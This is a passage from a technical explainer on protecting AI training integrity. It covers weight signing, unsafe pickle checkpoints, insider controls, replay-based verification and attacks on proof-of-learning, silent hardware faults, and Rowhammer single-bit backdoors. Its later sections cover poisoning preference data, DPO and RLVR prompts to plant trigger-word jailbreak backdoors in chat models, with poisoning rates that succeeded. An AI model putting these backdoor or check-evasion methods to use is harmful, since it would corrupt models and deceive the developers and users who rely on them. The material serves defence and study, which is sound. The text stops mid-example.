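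A hash is only useful if the person checking it has a trustworthy copy of the correct value. An insider who can replace a weights file can probably also replace a hash stored beside it. Digital signatures deal with this because the developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but can't produce a new one.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, worked with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer to release version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. Large models come as many separate files, so the tool hashes each one and signs a manifest of the hashes. Verification fails if a file has changed or gone missing. Developers can sign with their own keys or use a service called Sigstore, which issues a short-lived certificate to someone who logs in with a known identity. Sigstore also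 records the signing in a public log. Developers who use it have no long-lived key that could be stolen, and they can check the log for signatures they never intended to make.

Signing works well for files that should never change, such as a downloaded text encoder or an approved version of PyTorch. It is less helpful for a checkpoint from a run in progress, because the weights are supposed to change. Suppose an altered optimiser damages the weights on Monday and the pipeline signs the new checkpoint on Tuesday. Verification on Wednesday succeeds because the weights haven't changed since Tuesday, even though they were already damaged when the pipeline signed them.

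An insider might also alter the verification program, so the check should run on a system that the people working on the model can't modify. It should cover the training software as well as the weights.

### File formats that cannot run code

TechNode (2024), citing the Chinese news outlet Jiemian, reports that the intern exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to inject code into ByteDance's shared models. ByteDance has not confirmed this. The claim resembles the colleagues' allegation about checkpoints that gave access to the system. Both are technically plausible because many researchers store weights in a way that has a well-known weakness.

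For years PyTorch saved weights by default with pickle, a general-purpose Python format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and Python follows them when it loads the file. Those instructions can run any program, so someone who opens a stranger's checkpoint may give that stranger control of the machine before the model runs.

Hugging Face developed an alternative called safetensors. A safetensors file has a short header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the file contains no instructions to run. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has also refused by default to run arbitrary code from a checkpoint. Restricting what a file can run is harder to get right than using a format with no instructions. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers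 disclosed a flaw that let a malicious file run code in earlier versions even when the user had turned the restriction on.

Safe file formats protect the computer that loads a model, but they don't protect the model's objective. Converting a backdoored model from pickle to safetensors removes any malicious program from the file but leaves the backdoor in the weights.

### Permissions and two-person approval

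An industry insider quoted by Lv blamed the incident partly on a lack of "permission isolation", the practice of giving people access only to what their work requires. Tian's account supports this. He says the other intern had administrator rights and implies that he himself did not, yet he could still enter that intern's programs and stop them.

星島頭條's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper article, describes a separate criminal case in Beijing. An engineer surnamed Wang still had a working password after his department moved off a group of servers in August 2024. In September he logged in and used the highest administrator rights to delete another department's files. Cancelling the old accounts would have prevented this. The command ran for 17 hours and erased 89 terabytes of training material and models before maintenance staff noticed and stopped it. A court sentenced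 Wang to five years and ten months in prison.

Two-person approval prevents employees who need access from making certain changes alone, so a dishonest employee has to recruit or deceive a colleague. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to the weights of its most capable models. That measure was mainly meant to prevent theft, but the same rule can apply to changing weights.

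Applying the rule to everything would slow research, because researchers change their code many times a day. A colleague who has to approve every change will also soon stop reading carefully, and could easily miss a reversed sign, which is a single character in a long file. It makes more sense to require approval for changes to things that change rarely and affect many people, such as the shared copy of PyTorch, the optimiser for a major run or the file from which a run restarts. Everyday experiments can then go mostly without approval, provided that they can't write to anything shared.

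Logs help catch tampering that these rules fail to prevent. For each run, a useful log includes hashes of the code, software and starting weights, the seed, the data in the order it was used, the machines involved, and who logged in to them. Once the team at ByteDance knew which machine to examine, the login records narrowed the search to one person almost immediately. Logs should go to a separate system that staff working on the run can add to but not edit.

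### Replaying parts of a run

With good enough logs, a developer can check whether the recorded code and data produced the recorded weights. They load the checkpoint from the start of a training segment, repeat the updates with the logged data and a clean copy of the software, and compare the result with the checkpoint saved at the end. The two would differ if the original optimiser had secretly reversed some steps, or if someone had trained the model on extra documents and left them out of the log.

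Replaying everything would cost as much as the original training, so the checker picks segments at random. Suppose that a run has 1,000 segments, that someone tampered with 10 of them, and that the developer replays 200. The check misses the tampering only if all ten are among the 800 segments that nobody replays. The first has an 800 in 1,000 chance of that, the second a 799 in 999 chance, and so on:

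> 800/1000 × 799/999 × … × 791/991 ≈ 0.11

The developer therefore has about an 89% chance of catching at least one tampered segment, using a fifth of the run's compute. Replaying about 260 segments would raise the chance to 95%. Both figures hold only if the comparison always recognises a tampered segment.

Replay is much less likely to catch brief tampering. If only one segment is affected, replaying 200 misses it 80% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it requires 950 replays. Months of interference like that alleged at ByteDance would probably show up quickly, but someone who knows about the check has good reason to act only once. If someone replaces the weights after one segment ends and before the next begins, the tampering is easy to catch without replay because the hashes recorded at those two points won't match.

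The developer also has to store hashes of the records somewhere an insider can't reach before choosing which segments to replay. Otherwise an insider who learns the choice can tamper with other segments or rewrite the log.

Storing checkpoints adds to the cost. Replaying a segment trained with Adam requires the weights and two running averages for each weight. For a model with 13 billion weights, at four bytes per number, that is 156 gigabytes per checkpoint and about 156 terabytes for 1,000 of them. A large company can afford this, but most teams keep far fewer checkpoints.

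A less demanding check would have helped with some of the alleged ByteDance changes. When every machine is supposed to hold the same weights, the software can hash each copy after an update and compare the hashes. If the optimiser on one machine produced a wrong update, the comparison would reveal it the first time it happened. The comparison doesn't help if the same altered code runs on every machine, because all the copies will be wrong in the same way.

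### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

In 2021, Jia and colleagues turned replay into a formal scheme for settling ownership disputes in *Proof-of-Learning*. Someone who steals a finished model has the final weights but no record of how training reached them, so the real owner can prove they trained it by showing checkpoints, data and settings from the training run. A verifier replays the largest updates from each pass through the data and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the saved weights. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record should take at least as much work as training the model honestly.

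Other researchers soon found ways to forge a proof with less computation. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that a thief can invent a series of checkpoints leading to the stolen weights, then make tiny changes to the data so that each step seems to follow from the last. In 2023, Fang and colleagues, including several of the scheme's inventors, published *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They found that a verifier could block the earlier attacks by changing its settings, but they also presented new attacks that worked across different settings and took less computation. They concluded that a provably robust version would require a better theory of how neural networks learn.

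These attacks matter less to a developer checking its own staff than to a court or regulator checking the developer, because the forger in these papers controls the entire record. An insider who tampers with a few segments usually doesn't control all of it, particularly if the developer records the data and code in a separate log during the run. The developer can also replay segments chosen at random. The original scheme mainly checked the largest updates, so tampering in smaller ones could go unnoticed.

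Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed two further defences in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* in 2023. First, the trainer commits to a random seed before the run, so it can't pick a convenient data order. Second, the verifier uses the tendency of a model to fit data it has just seen slightly better than other data. If a checkpoint doesn't show this improvement on the documents logged as its most recent training data, the log is probably false. These checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. However, a few hundred documents left out of the log are harder to detect than logged documents that were never used, because the verifier doesn't know what text to test for.

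### Arithmetic that does not repeat exactly

All of these schemes must allow for small differences, because two untampered runs of the same code on the same data can end with slightly different weights. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

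Training chips keep more digits than this, but they add up vast quantities of numbers in parallel. The order of addition can depend on which part of the chip finishes first, and different chip models divide the work differently. Each update starts from the previous one's result, so tiny differences can grow over a segment. The hash of the replayed weights will then almost certainly differ from the recorded one, even if nobody has tampered with anything.

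The verifier therefore has to allow some distance between the two results, which an attacker can exploit. Each replay starts from the recorded checkpoint, so the verifier measures only the deviation added in that segment. Over 1,000 segments, an attacker who always pushes in the same direction could in principle move the weights by up to 1,000 times the allowance for one segment. Rounding errors point in different directions and largely cancel out. If they were fully independent, they would add up to only about 32 times the typical error in one segment (the square root of 1,000). Ordinary training might counteract the attacker's push, but it is unlikely to if the push affects only rare inputs.

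The simplest remedy is to replay training on the same type of chip with the same software, set to do additions in a fixed order. PyTorch has settings for this, but they slow training down and don't guarantee the same result on other hardware. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh presented a method for replaying training on different types of chip. The trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds the results at regular points, which usually removes small differences between chips. When a number is so close to a rounding boundary that two chips might round it differently, the trainer records which way it was rounded, and the verifier rounds it the same way. They reproduced training exactly across three types of NVIDIA chip, for an image model with 23 million weights and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million.

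If a training run can be repeated exactly, the checker doesn't have to allow for small differences between runs and can easily locate a disagreement. When an honest replay of the full run ends with different weights, the checker can compare hashes at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. Ten comparisons are enough to find the first bad segment out of 1,000.

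Cryptographers have also developed proofs that someone carried out a computation correctly, which a verifier can check without repeating the computation. Producing these proofs is still far too slow for large models. In 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single update of a network with 10 million weights, and a language model may have thousands of times as many weights and need hundreds of thousands of updates.

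Even an exact replay can only test whether the logged inputs produce the saved weights. If two reviewers approve an optimiser with a hidden flaw, or the log includes a poisoned document that nobody recognised, the replay reproduces the same corrupted weights and every hash matches.

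## Hardware faults and bit flips that change weights

Replaying a training run can also produce different weights if a chip miscalculates. Failing chips usually crash or report an error, but some return a wrong number and keep running, an error engineers call silent data corruption. The usual causes are manufacturing defects and ageing parts. Many defective chips miscalculate only when they are hot or heavily loaded, so they can pass a test and fail later. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older problem of stray bit flips. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 chips would contain about 16 faulty ones.

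### How often large training runs hit it

In its *Gemini* report (2023), Google expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. Meta saw a similar rate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, and *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) attributes six of them to silent data corruption, or about one every nine days.

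Newer figures are higher, partly because the runs are bigger and the monitoring is better. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Meta reports that silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total, in a job on about 32,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training). Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, and finding a cause took between several hours and several days. In the run that *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes, Google repeated about 0.25% of the steps because they looked suspicious. 6% of those repeats confirmed a hardware error, which is about one corrupted step in 6,700 across the run.

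All these figures count only the faults that somebody noticed.

### What fifteen faulty machines did to training

Ma and colleagues obtained fifteen faulty machines that a cloud provider had kept out of service after they failed its tests. One of the tests trains a small language model and compares the results with known correct values. Some of the machines were healthy at first and started failing only after being used for training.

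Researchers paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, with the same data. Their compiler fixed the order of every operation, so healthy machines gave identical results and any difference had to come from a fault.

The researchers first compared individual calculations inside the model on faulty and healthy machines, copying the correct values onto the faulty machine after each one so that errors couldn't build up. The worst machine produced wrong values 2.9% of the time in one type of calculation, while three machines produced none. Errors tended to come in bursts, and some values were off by a factor of more than 100.

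Next they compared gradients, resetting the faulty machine's weights after every update. Even on the worst machine, the error never exceeded 5.1% of the true gradient's size.

Finally, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate over 2,500 updates of a model with about 8 billion weights. The loss on every faulty machine was almost identical to that on the healthy one, but the weights drifted away from the healthy machine's. On most machines they drifted at similar rates, even though some machines made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that a small error is enough to push training onto a different path, and that training itself then widens the gap.

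They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, on six sets of questions. Most of the models trained on faulty machines scored about as well as those trained on a healthy one. On mathematics questions, up to 42% of their answers differed from those of the healthy machine's model, but shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 57% of the answers. One faulty machine produced models with zero accuracy on two of the six sets, compared with 91% and 87% on the healthy machine. On the first of these sets, the loss jumped near the end of training and had no time to recover.

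A hardware fault means the computer did not carry out the updates as written, but it usually changes the model's behaviour no more than reshuffling the training data would. The experiments were harsher than a large run in that the faulty machine did all the computing, rather than being one among thousands. But they were also short, and a production run lasting months gives a fault more time to do damage.

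### Four ways to flip a bit in the number 0.5

The effect of a wrong bit depends heavily on which bit it is. Developers often train in bfloat16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The value is

> (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction/128)

A weight of 0.5 has a sign of 0, an exponent of 126 (01111110 in binary) and a fraction of 0, which gives 2^(−1) × 1.

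| Bit that flips | Calculation | New weight | Effect on the loss curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 2^(−1) × (1 + 1/128) | about 0.504 | None that anyone could see |
| Sign bit | −2^(−1) | −0.5 | Usually none |
| Lowest exponent bit | 2^(127 − 127) | 1 | Usually none |
| Highest exponent bit | 2^(254 − 127) | about 1.7 × 10^38 | An immediate jump, or no valid loss at all |

The fraction flip increases this weight by the smallest amount the format allows. The sign flip changes the weight more, but it affects only one weight among billions, and its effect on the loss is smaller than the normal variation between batches. Flipping the highest exponent bit produces 1.7 × 10^38, about half the largest number that bfloat16 can hold. Multiplying that by almost any number larger than 2 causes an overflow, and the model soon outputs "not a number", the computer's marker for an undefined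 result.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training a small language model in bfloat16. Only flipping the five highest exponent bits measurably affected the final loss. In a follow-up test of individual calculations, the weights always ended up different from those of a fault-free run, even when the loss stayed normal.

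Large errors can be less visible than expected because developers usually cap the length of the gradient. If the gradient is longer than the cap, the software multiplies it by the cap divided by its length. When a fault makes the length infinite, that factor is zero, and the software discards the whole batch. In a large run, this would waste every machine's work for that step, and the optimiser would keep moving in the direction of its earlier updates.

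Hardware faults can also do more than flip a single bit. In the GPU fault simulations of *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip patterns, and some faults replaced the value with zero or infinity.

### Flipping bits on purpose

Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. Reading one row over and over makes the cells in nearby rows leak faster, and if a cell loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. Causing bit flips this way is called Rowhammer. An attacker can do this by reading only their own memory, so the permissions that stop one user from writing to another's data don't prevent it.

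Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card. They produced eight flips in the parts of an NVIDIA A6000 that they tested, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. They then attacked five image classifiers stored in another 16-bit format. A single flip in the highest exponent bit of one weight cut the classifiers' accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. Flips in the fraction bits had almost no effect.

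The attacker has to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when a cloud provider shares one GPU among customers, and has to get the victim's weights stored in memory that includes a weak cell. Lin and colleagues also assumed that the memory's error correction was off. The attack sabotages the classifier in a way that anyone using it would notice at once.

### A backdoor from a single bit

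Planting a backdoor with bit flips is harder, because the model has to keep working. Tol, Islam and colleagues were the first to do it on real hardware, using several flips (*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, 2021). Li, Meng and colleagues later did it with a single flip (*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, 2025).

The attack changes a weight in the last layer of an image classifier that connects an internal unit to the score for one class. In one example, the weight is 0.75, and flipping its lowest exponent bit doubles it to 1.5. The unit's output on an ordinary image is about 0.1, so the flip raises the class score by only 0.1 × (1.5 − 0.75) = 0.075, and the classifier behaves as before. The attacker then designs a faint pattern that raises the unit's output to 10 when added to an image. With the pattern present, the weight contributes 10 × 1.5 = 15 to the score, which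 is usually enough to make the classifier choose that class.

Across four classifiers, including one for traffic signs, the trigger worked 99.6% of the time on average, and ordinary accuracy fell by 0.06 percentage points. Neither the flip nor the pattern had much effect on its own. On a classifier with ten classes, the flip alone sent images to the chosen class about 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance, and the pattern alone did so 14% of the time. These models used 32-bit numbers, but *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, 2025) reports similar success on image models that store their weights as small integers.

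*What Are the Prerequisites?*, a page on the website for the 32-bit attack, lists what an attacker would need: a program running on the same physical machine as the model, vulnerable memory, knowledge of the model's weights and some sample data, and a way to feed the model images containing the trigger. Li and colleagues themselves consider the practical risk low. *ROBBIN* (2026) adds that only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, that their positions vary between chips, and that hammering often flips other bits too. An extra flip in a high exponent bit could wreck the model and reveal the attack.

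A random fault is very unlikely to do the same thing. The ten-class model has about 11 million weights of 32 bits each, or about 360 million bits, and its last layer contains 789 weights with a suitable bit. A random flip would hit one of those bits about once in 450,000 times, and even then there would be no trigger, because nobody would have designed one. Random faults mostly do nothing or make a model worse, and giving it a chosen new behaviour requires someone to select the bit.

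Even then, the attacker in these experiments only makes the model mislabel an image, and nothing in the results suggests that one bit could give a language model something as broad as a secret loyalty. A flip in a deployed model also disappears when the operator reloads the weights from disk. Li and colleagues point out that a flip late in training would be permanent, because the developer would save it with the model. But someone who can run programs inside a private training cluster can often edit the weight files directly, which is much easier than flipping a bit in memory.

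### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each small block of data. The usual kind can correct one flipped bit per block and detect, but not correct, two. If three flip, it may "correct" the wrong bit and pass on bad data.

All eight flips in the 2025 GPU attack were single-bit errors, which error correction can fix, so it would have stopped the attack. Lin and colleagues found that error correction slowed AI programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%, and its check bits take up about 6.5% of the memory.

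This defence looks weaker after *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed how to hammer GPU memory much harder. The team produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs, compared with 16 for the earlier attack. They found 387 double flips and two triple flips. With error correction on, double flips crashed an A6000 about once an hour. The team could also take over the machine, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an error it can't fix. This is more worrying than the flips themselves, because someone who controls the machine can write any weights they like. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed a similar problem with error-correcting memory in ordinary servers.

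The largest training runs mostly use GPUs with a different type of memory. The 2025 attack produced no visible flips on one of these, the A100, though that GPU's built-in error correction may have hidden some.

Error-correcting memory protects numbers only while they are stored. It doesn't help when a chip reads two correct numbers and multiplies them wrongly.

### Repeating the computation

The most direct way to catch a miscalculation is to repeat the calculation, preferably on another chip, since a chip with a permanent defect could give the same wrong answer twice. Repeating every calculation would double the computation, so developers repeat only some of them.

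Google repeats any training step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each chip to find the one at fault. Altenbernd and colleagues tested a version of this that flags sudden jumps in the size of the updates. Injected faults raised their smallest model's final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating the flagged steps brought it back to 3.50. They switched the fault off during the repeat, which made the test somewhat easier. Monitoring slowed training by about 1%. The method in *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) always repeats one especially sensitive part of the model's calculations and monitors others, which slows training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

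Most of the errors on the fifteen faulty machines looked normal, so repeating only suspicious steps would miss them. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a spare copy of the model that repeats a different machine group's work at each step and compares the gradients. With 1,000 groups, the spare adds 0.1% to the hardware and checks each group once every 1,000 steps. It would catch a group that always miscalculates within 1,000 steps, but would take about 100,000 steps on average to catch one that miscalculates on a random 1% of its steps.

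### Checksums on matrix products

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and there is a cheap way to check a product without repeating it. Suppose a chip has to multiply

> A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], and the correct answer is C = [19 22; 43 50]

where a semicolon starts a new row. Adding up each row of B gives 11 and 15. Multiplying A by those two sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. These should equal the row sums of C, and they do: 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93.

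If the chip returns 54 instead of 50, the second row of C adds up to 97, 4 too high. The same check on the columns shows that the second column's sum is also 4 too high, so the error must be where that row and column meet, and subtracting 4 corrects it. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the row check takes about 0.05% as much arithmetic as the multiplication.

Rounding makes this check much less useful in practice. The two sums differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the check needs a tolerance. The standard formula for the tolerance is valid only if the number of terms in each sum times the format's relative rounding error is below about 0.01. With 4,096 terms, that product is 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers but 32 for bfloat16. When Ma and colleagues ran the check in bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy machines. In 32-bit arithmetic, it regularly flagged only one of the faulty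 machines. They suspect that many errors were too small or happened outside the matrix products, and that the extra checking may have reduced the load that provoked the faults.

*Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) tries to set a tolerance for bfloat16 from measurements of 20,000 fault-free products on one type of chip. Models that calculate with integers need no tolerance because integer sums are exact. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) uses this to find the exact position and size of an error.

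Checksums on matrix products also don't catch a weight that was already wrong. If an attacker changes the weight matrix B before the multiplication, both sides of the check use the altered B and still agree. To detect the change, the operator would have to calculate the row sums of B from a trusted copy beforehand.

### Hashing weights in memory

A finished model's weights should stay constant while it is in use, so the operator can hash them in memory at regular intervals and compare the result with the hash of the approved file. Each check catches any flipped bit still in memory, including sign and fraction flips that would not show up in a loss curve.

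Li and colleagues note that an attacker can flip a bit just after one check and use the backdoor until the next, which could be up to an hour if checks run hourly. Checking more often means reading more data, because each check has to read every weight. For a model with 13 billion weights in bfloat16, that is 26 gigabytes per check.

During training the weights change at every update, so there is no approved hash to compare them with. Comparing hashes across machines, which would have helped at ByteDance, catches a bit that flips in one copy of the weights, but it misses a miscalculated gradient because averaging the gradients spreads the error to every copy.

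## Poisoned human feedback that corrupts the reward

A person who supplies feedback can corrupt the reward without breaking into anything and, unlike a random hardware fault, can choose what to corrupt. Companies collect comparisons from paid raters and sometimes thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users. Hashes and signatures can't detect a rater who lies about which answer is better, because no file has been tampered with.

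### How comparisons become a score

The reward model has to turn raters' choices between two answers, A and B, into a score for each answer, written r. Developers usually do this with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952:

> probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This probability is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. A gap of zero gives 50%, and adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability. The loss works as in pretraining, with the rater's choice in place of the next token.

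Suppose that 90% of raters prefer a harmless answer to a harmful one. The gap that fits their choices best is

> ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

Training settles there because the gradients cancel. At that gap, each comparison that favours the harmless answer pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.1, and each one that favours the harmful answer pushes it down with a strength of 0.9, so nine of the first kind balance one of the second.

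Now suppose a few prompts contain a rare trigger word, and an attacker reverses the comparisons on those prompts so that 90% favour the harmful answer. The best-fitting gap for these prompts becomes −2.2. It stays at 2.2 for ordinary prompts because their comparisons haven't changed.

In this calculation, the result depends on the poisoned share of the comparisons that contain the trigger, not on the size of the whole dataset. If the attacker reverses a fraction q of those comparisons, the share favouring the harmless answer is 0.9 − 0.8q, and the gap changes sign once q passes one half. An attacker who picks a word that nobody else uses controls all of the triggered comparisons from the start, but one who picks a common word has to outnumber the honest raters who also use it.

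A real reward model doesn't keep a separate tally for each word, so it still needs enough examples to learn the exception. But experiments fit the general idea. In *PoisonBench* (2024), Fu, Sharma and colleagues poisoned 3% of a set of comparisons to make models mention Tesla after a trigger. Mentions rose by 97 and 99 percentage points in two models when the trigger was "SUDO", but by only 7 and 3 points when it was "please". Fu and colleagues suggest that triggers work better when they don't fit the surrounding text. Ordinary prompts are also unlikely to contain such triggers.

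### The first full demonstration

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) carried this attack through from false comparisons to a finished chat model. Their attacker is a rater who writes requests for harmful material, adds the word SUDO, and marks the more harmful answer as the harmless one. The attacker wants the model to comply with any request containing SUDO but refuse other dangerous requests.

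They simulated this with about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had published. For each comparison, the same rater had written the prompt and ranked the answers. They added SUDO to a random subset of the prompts and swapped the labels. Then they trained reward models from the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model scored the safer answer higher.

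| Comparisons poisoned | 7 billion, no trigger | 7 billion, trigger | 13 billion, no trigger | 13 billion, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

Reversing every judgement would lower the reward model's accuracy from 73.3% to 26.7%, so the reversal at 10% poisoning is almost complete. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changes. Poisoning only the most harmful conversations worked about as well as poisoning random ones, and six other triggers, including a single dollar sign, gave similar results.

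The chat models were much harder to corrupt than the reward models. Rando and Tramèr trained them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, using the poisoned 7-billion-weight reward models. The backdoor appeared in both sizes of chat model only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, roughly ten times the share that had pushed the reward model's accuracy below 50%. At 3%, it appeared if they ran PPO for two passes through the data, or if they poisoned only conversations about murder. The backdoor from the murder-only poisoning worked mostly on that topic.

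### Why a corrupted reward may not corrupt the model

The policy is the model trained on the reward model's scores. A poisoned reward model can only score what the policy writes. If the policy refuses every request during training that contains the trigger, it never receives the high score for complying, so training cannot reinforce compliance.

Suppose the policy initially complies with one harmful request in a thousand and answers each prompt once. With 212 triggered prompts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.999^212, or about 19%. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons gives about 2,100 triggered prompts and raises the chance to about 88%. These estimates assume that the developer reuses the raters' prompts for reinforcement learning, as Rando and Tramèr did. If the developer uses other prompts, the trigger may never appear in training.

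Developers also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting version, with a setting β for the strength of the penalty. For a given reward, the best the policy can do under that penalty is

> new odds of the harmful answer = old odds × e^(gap / β)

where the gap is now the harmful answer's lead in the scores. With β = 1, a lead of 2.2 multiplies the odds by nine, so an answer that the policy gave once in a thousand times becomes one that it gives about nine times in a thousand. With β = 0.25, the same lead multiplies the odds by 6,561 and makes the harmful answer the usual one. Accuracy figures hide this because they count which score is higher and ignore by how much. Rando and Tramèr found that more poisoning also made the reward model's wrong judgements more confident.

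*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that a poisoned reward has little effect unless the policy already tends to produce the behavior it rewards. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons alone had almost no effect on the model after PPO. The researchers then also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples used in the earlier fine-tuning, about 90 examples. This taught the model to comply after the trigger, which gave the corrupted reward a behavior to reinforce. Clean PPO seemed to remove that backdoor, but PPO against the poisoned reward model preserved it in models of 4 billion and 8 billion weights, though not in one of 1.7 billion.

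This result also casts some doubt on the 5% figure from 2023. Rando and Tramèr included the poisoned conversations in their fine-tuning data for simplicity. They say the attack works without that step, but Sanderson and colleagues found it mostly doesn't. The two teams used different models and settings, so it is better to treat 5% as one measurement than as a threshold.

### Direct preference optimisation

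Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula for the odds so that the policy supplies its own score:

> score of an answer = β × ln(probability under the policy / probability under its starting version)

DPO puts this score into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The harmful answer is already in the dataset, so the policy doesn't have to find it by chance. This should make poisoning easier, and it does in the newest tests of harmful compliance. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 1.5% of the comparisons for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, the model complied with 92.8% of triggered harmful requests. At 2%, it complied with all of them.

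In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) reduced the share of comparisons that had to be poisoned to 0.5%, but only by first training a clean copy of the model and using it to pick the most influential comparisons. Those comparisons differed between models, so an ordinary rater could hardly choose them in advance. When comparisons were selected at random, the attack needed 4% to 5%. Without a trigger, even careful selection required about 25%, because honest labels on the same kind of prompt counteract the false ones.

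Even with DPO, a model can learn to prefer poisoned answers without reliably writing them. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an attempt to make models volunteer a negative opinion of AI when a certain topic came up. With 10% of the comparisons poisoned, the attack worked 30% of the time on one model and 7% on another, although both had learned to prefer the poisoned answers. One possible reason is that DPO only has to widen the gap in likelihood between the chosen and rejected answers. It can do that by making the rejected answer less likely, without making the chosen one likely enough for the model to write it.

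Results also vary widely between models. Fu and colleagues poisoned 22 models through DPO, and the average rise in mentions of a planted brand or political topic ranged from less than 1 to 82 percentage points. Bigger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. Fu and colleagues had another model write the planted text into the preferred answers, which a rater who only ranks answers can't do.

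### Thumbs up from ordinary users

A user can't write a model's answers, but can steer the model towards particular ones. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues simulated a user who asks a model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on 2,000 pieces of feedback, a tenth of them poisoned, using a method that learns from single ratings rather than pairs. Its preference for false claims about an invented animal rose from 5% to 65% on multiple-choice questions.

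For false financial news, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings. A hundred of them mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a 73% success rate. Poisoned pretraining documents show the same pattern, probably for the same reason.

Multiple-choice questions overstate the danger, though. When the model answered freely, it mostly reverted to what it had learned before. Even with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it repeated the false claims in only 16% of its answers. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of free answers with just 200 poisoned ratings. The model had already learned the insecure pattern, so the feedback only had to make it more frequent. Under DPO, the effects on the invented animal were much weaker, at 11% on multiple choice and 5% in free answers.

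### Answers that a program checks

Much recent training on mathematics and code uses a program to check the answers, so there are no human comparisons to poison, as Sanderson and colleagues point out. But an attacker can still poison the problems. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by altering only the prompts, while the checker worked as designed.

The poisoned prompts combined a harmful request with an ordinary problem, and their instructions led a model that refused to stop before answering the problem. The checker evaluated only that answer, so a response that complied with the harmful request and then solved the problem earned the reward, while a refusal earned nothing.

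The usual training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes this efficient. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the method scores each one by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the spread. Suppose one answer in eight complies and earns 1, while seven refuse and earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the spread is about 0.33, so the compliant answer gets

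> (1 − 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ 2.6

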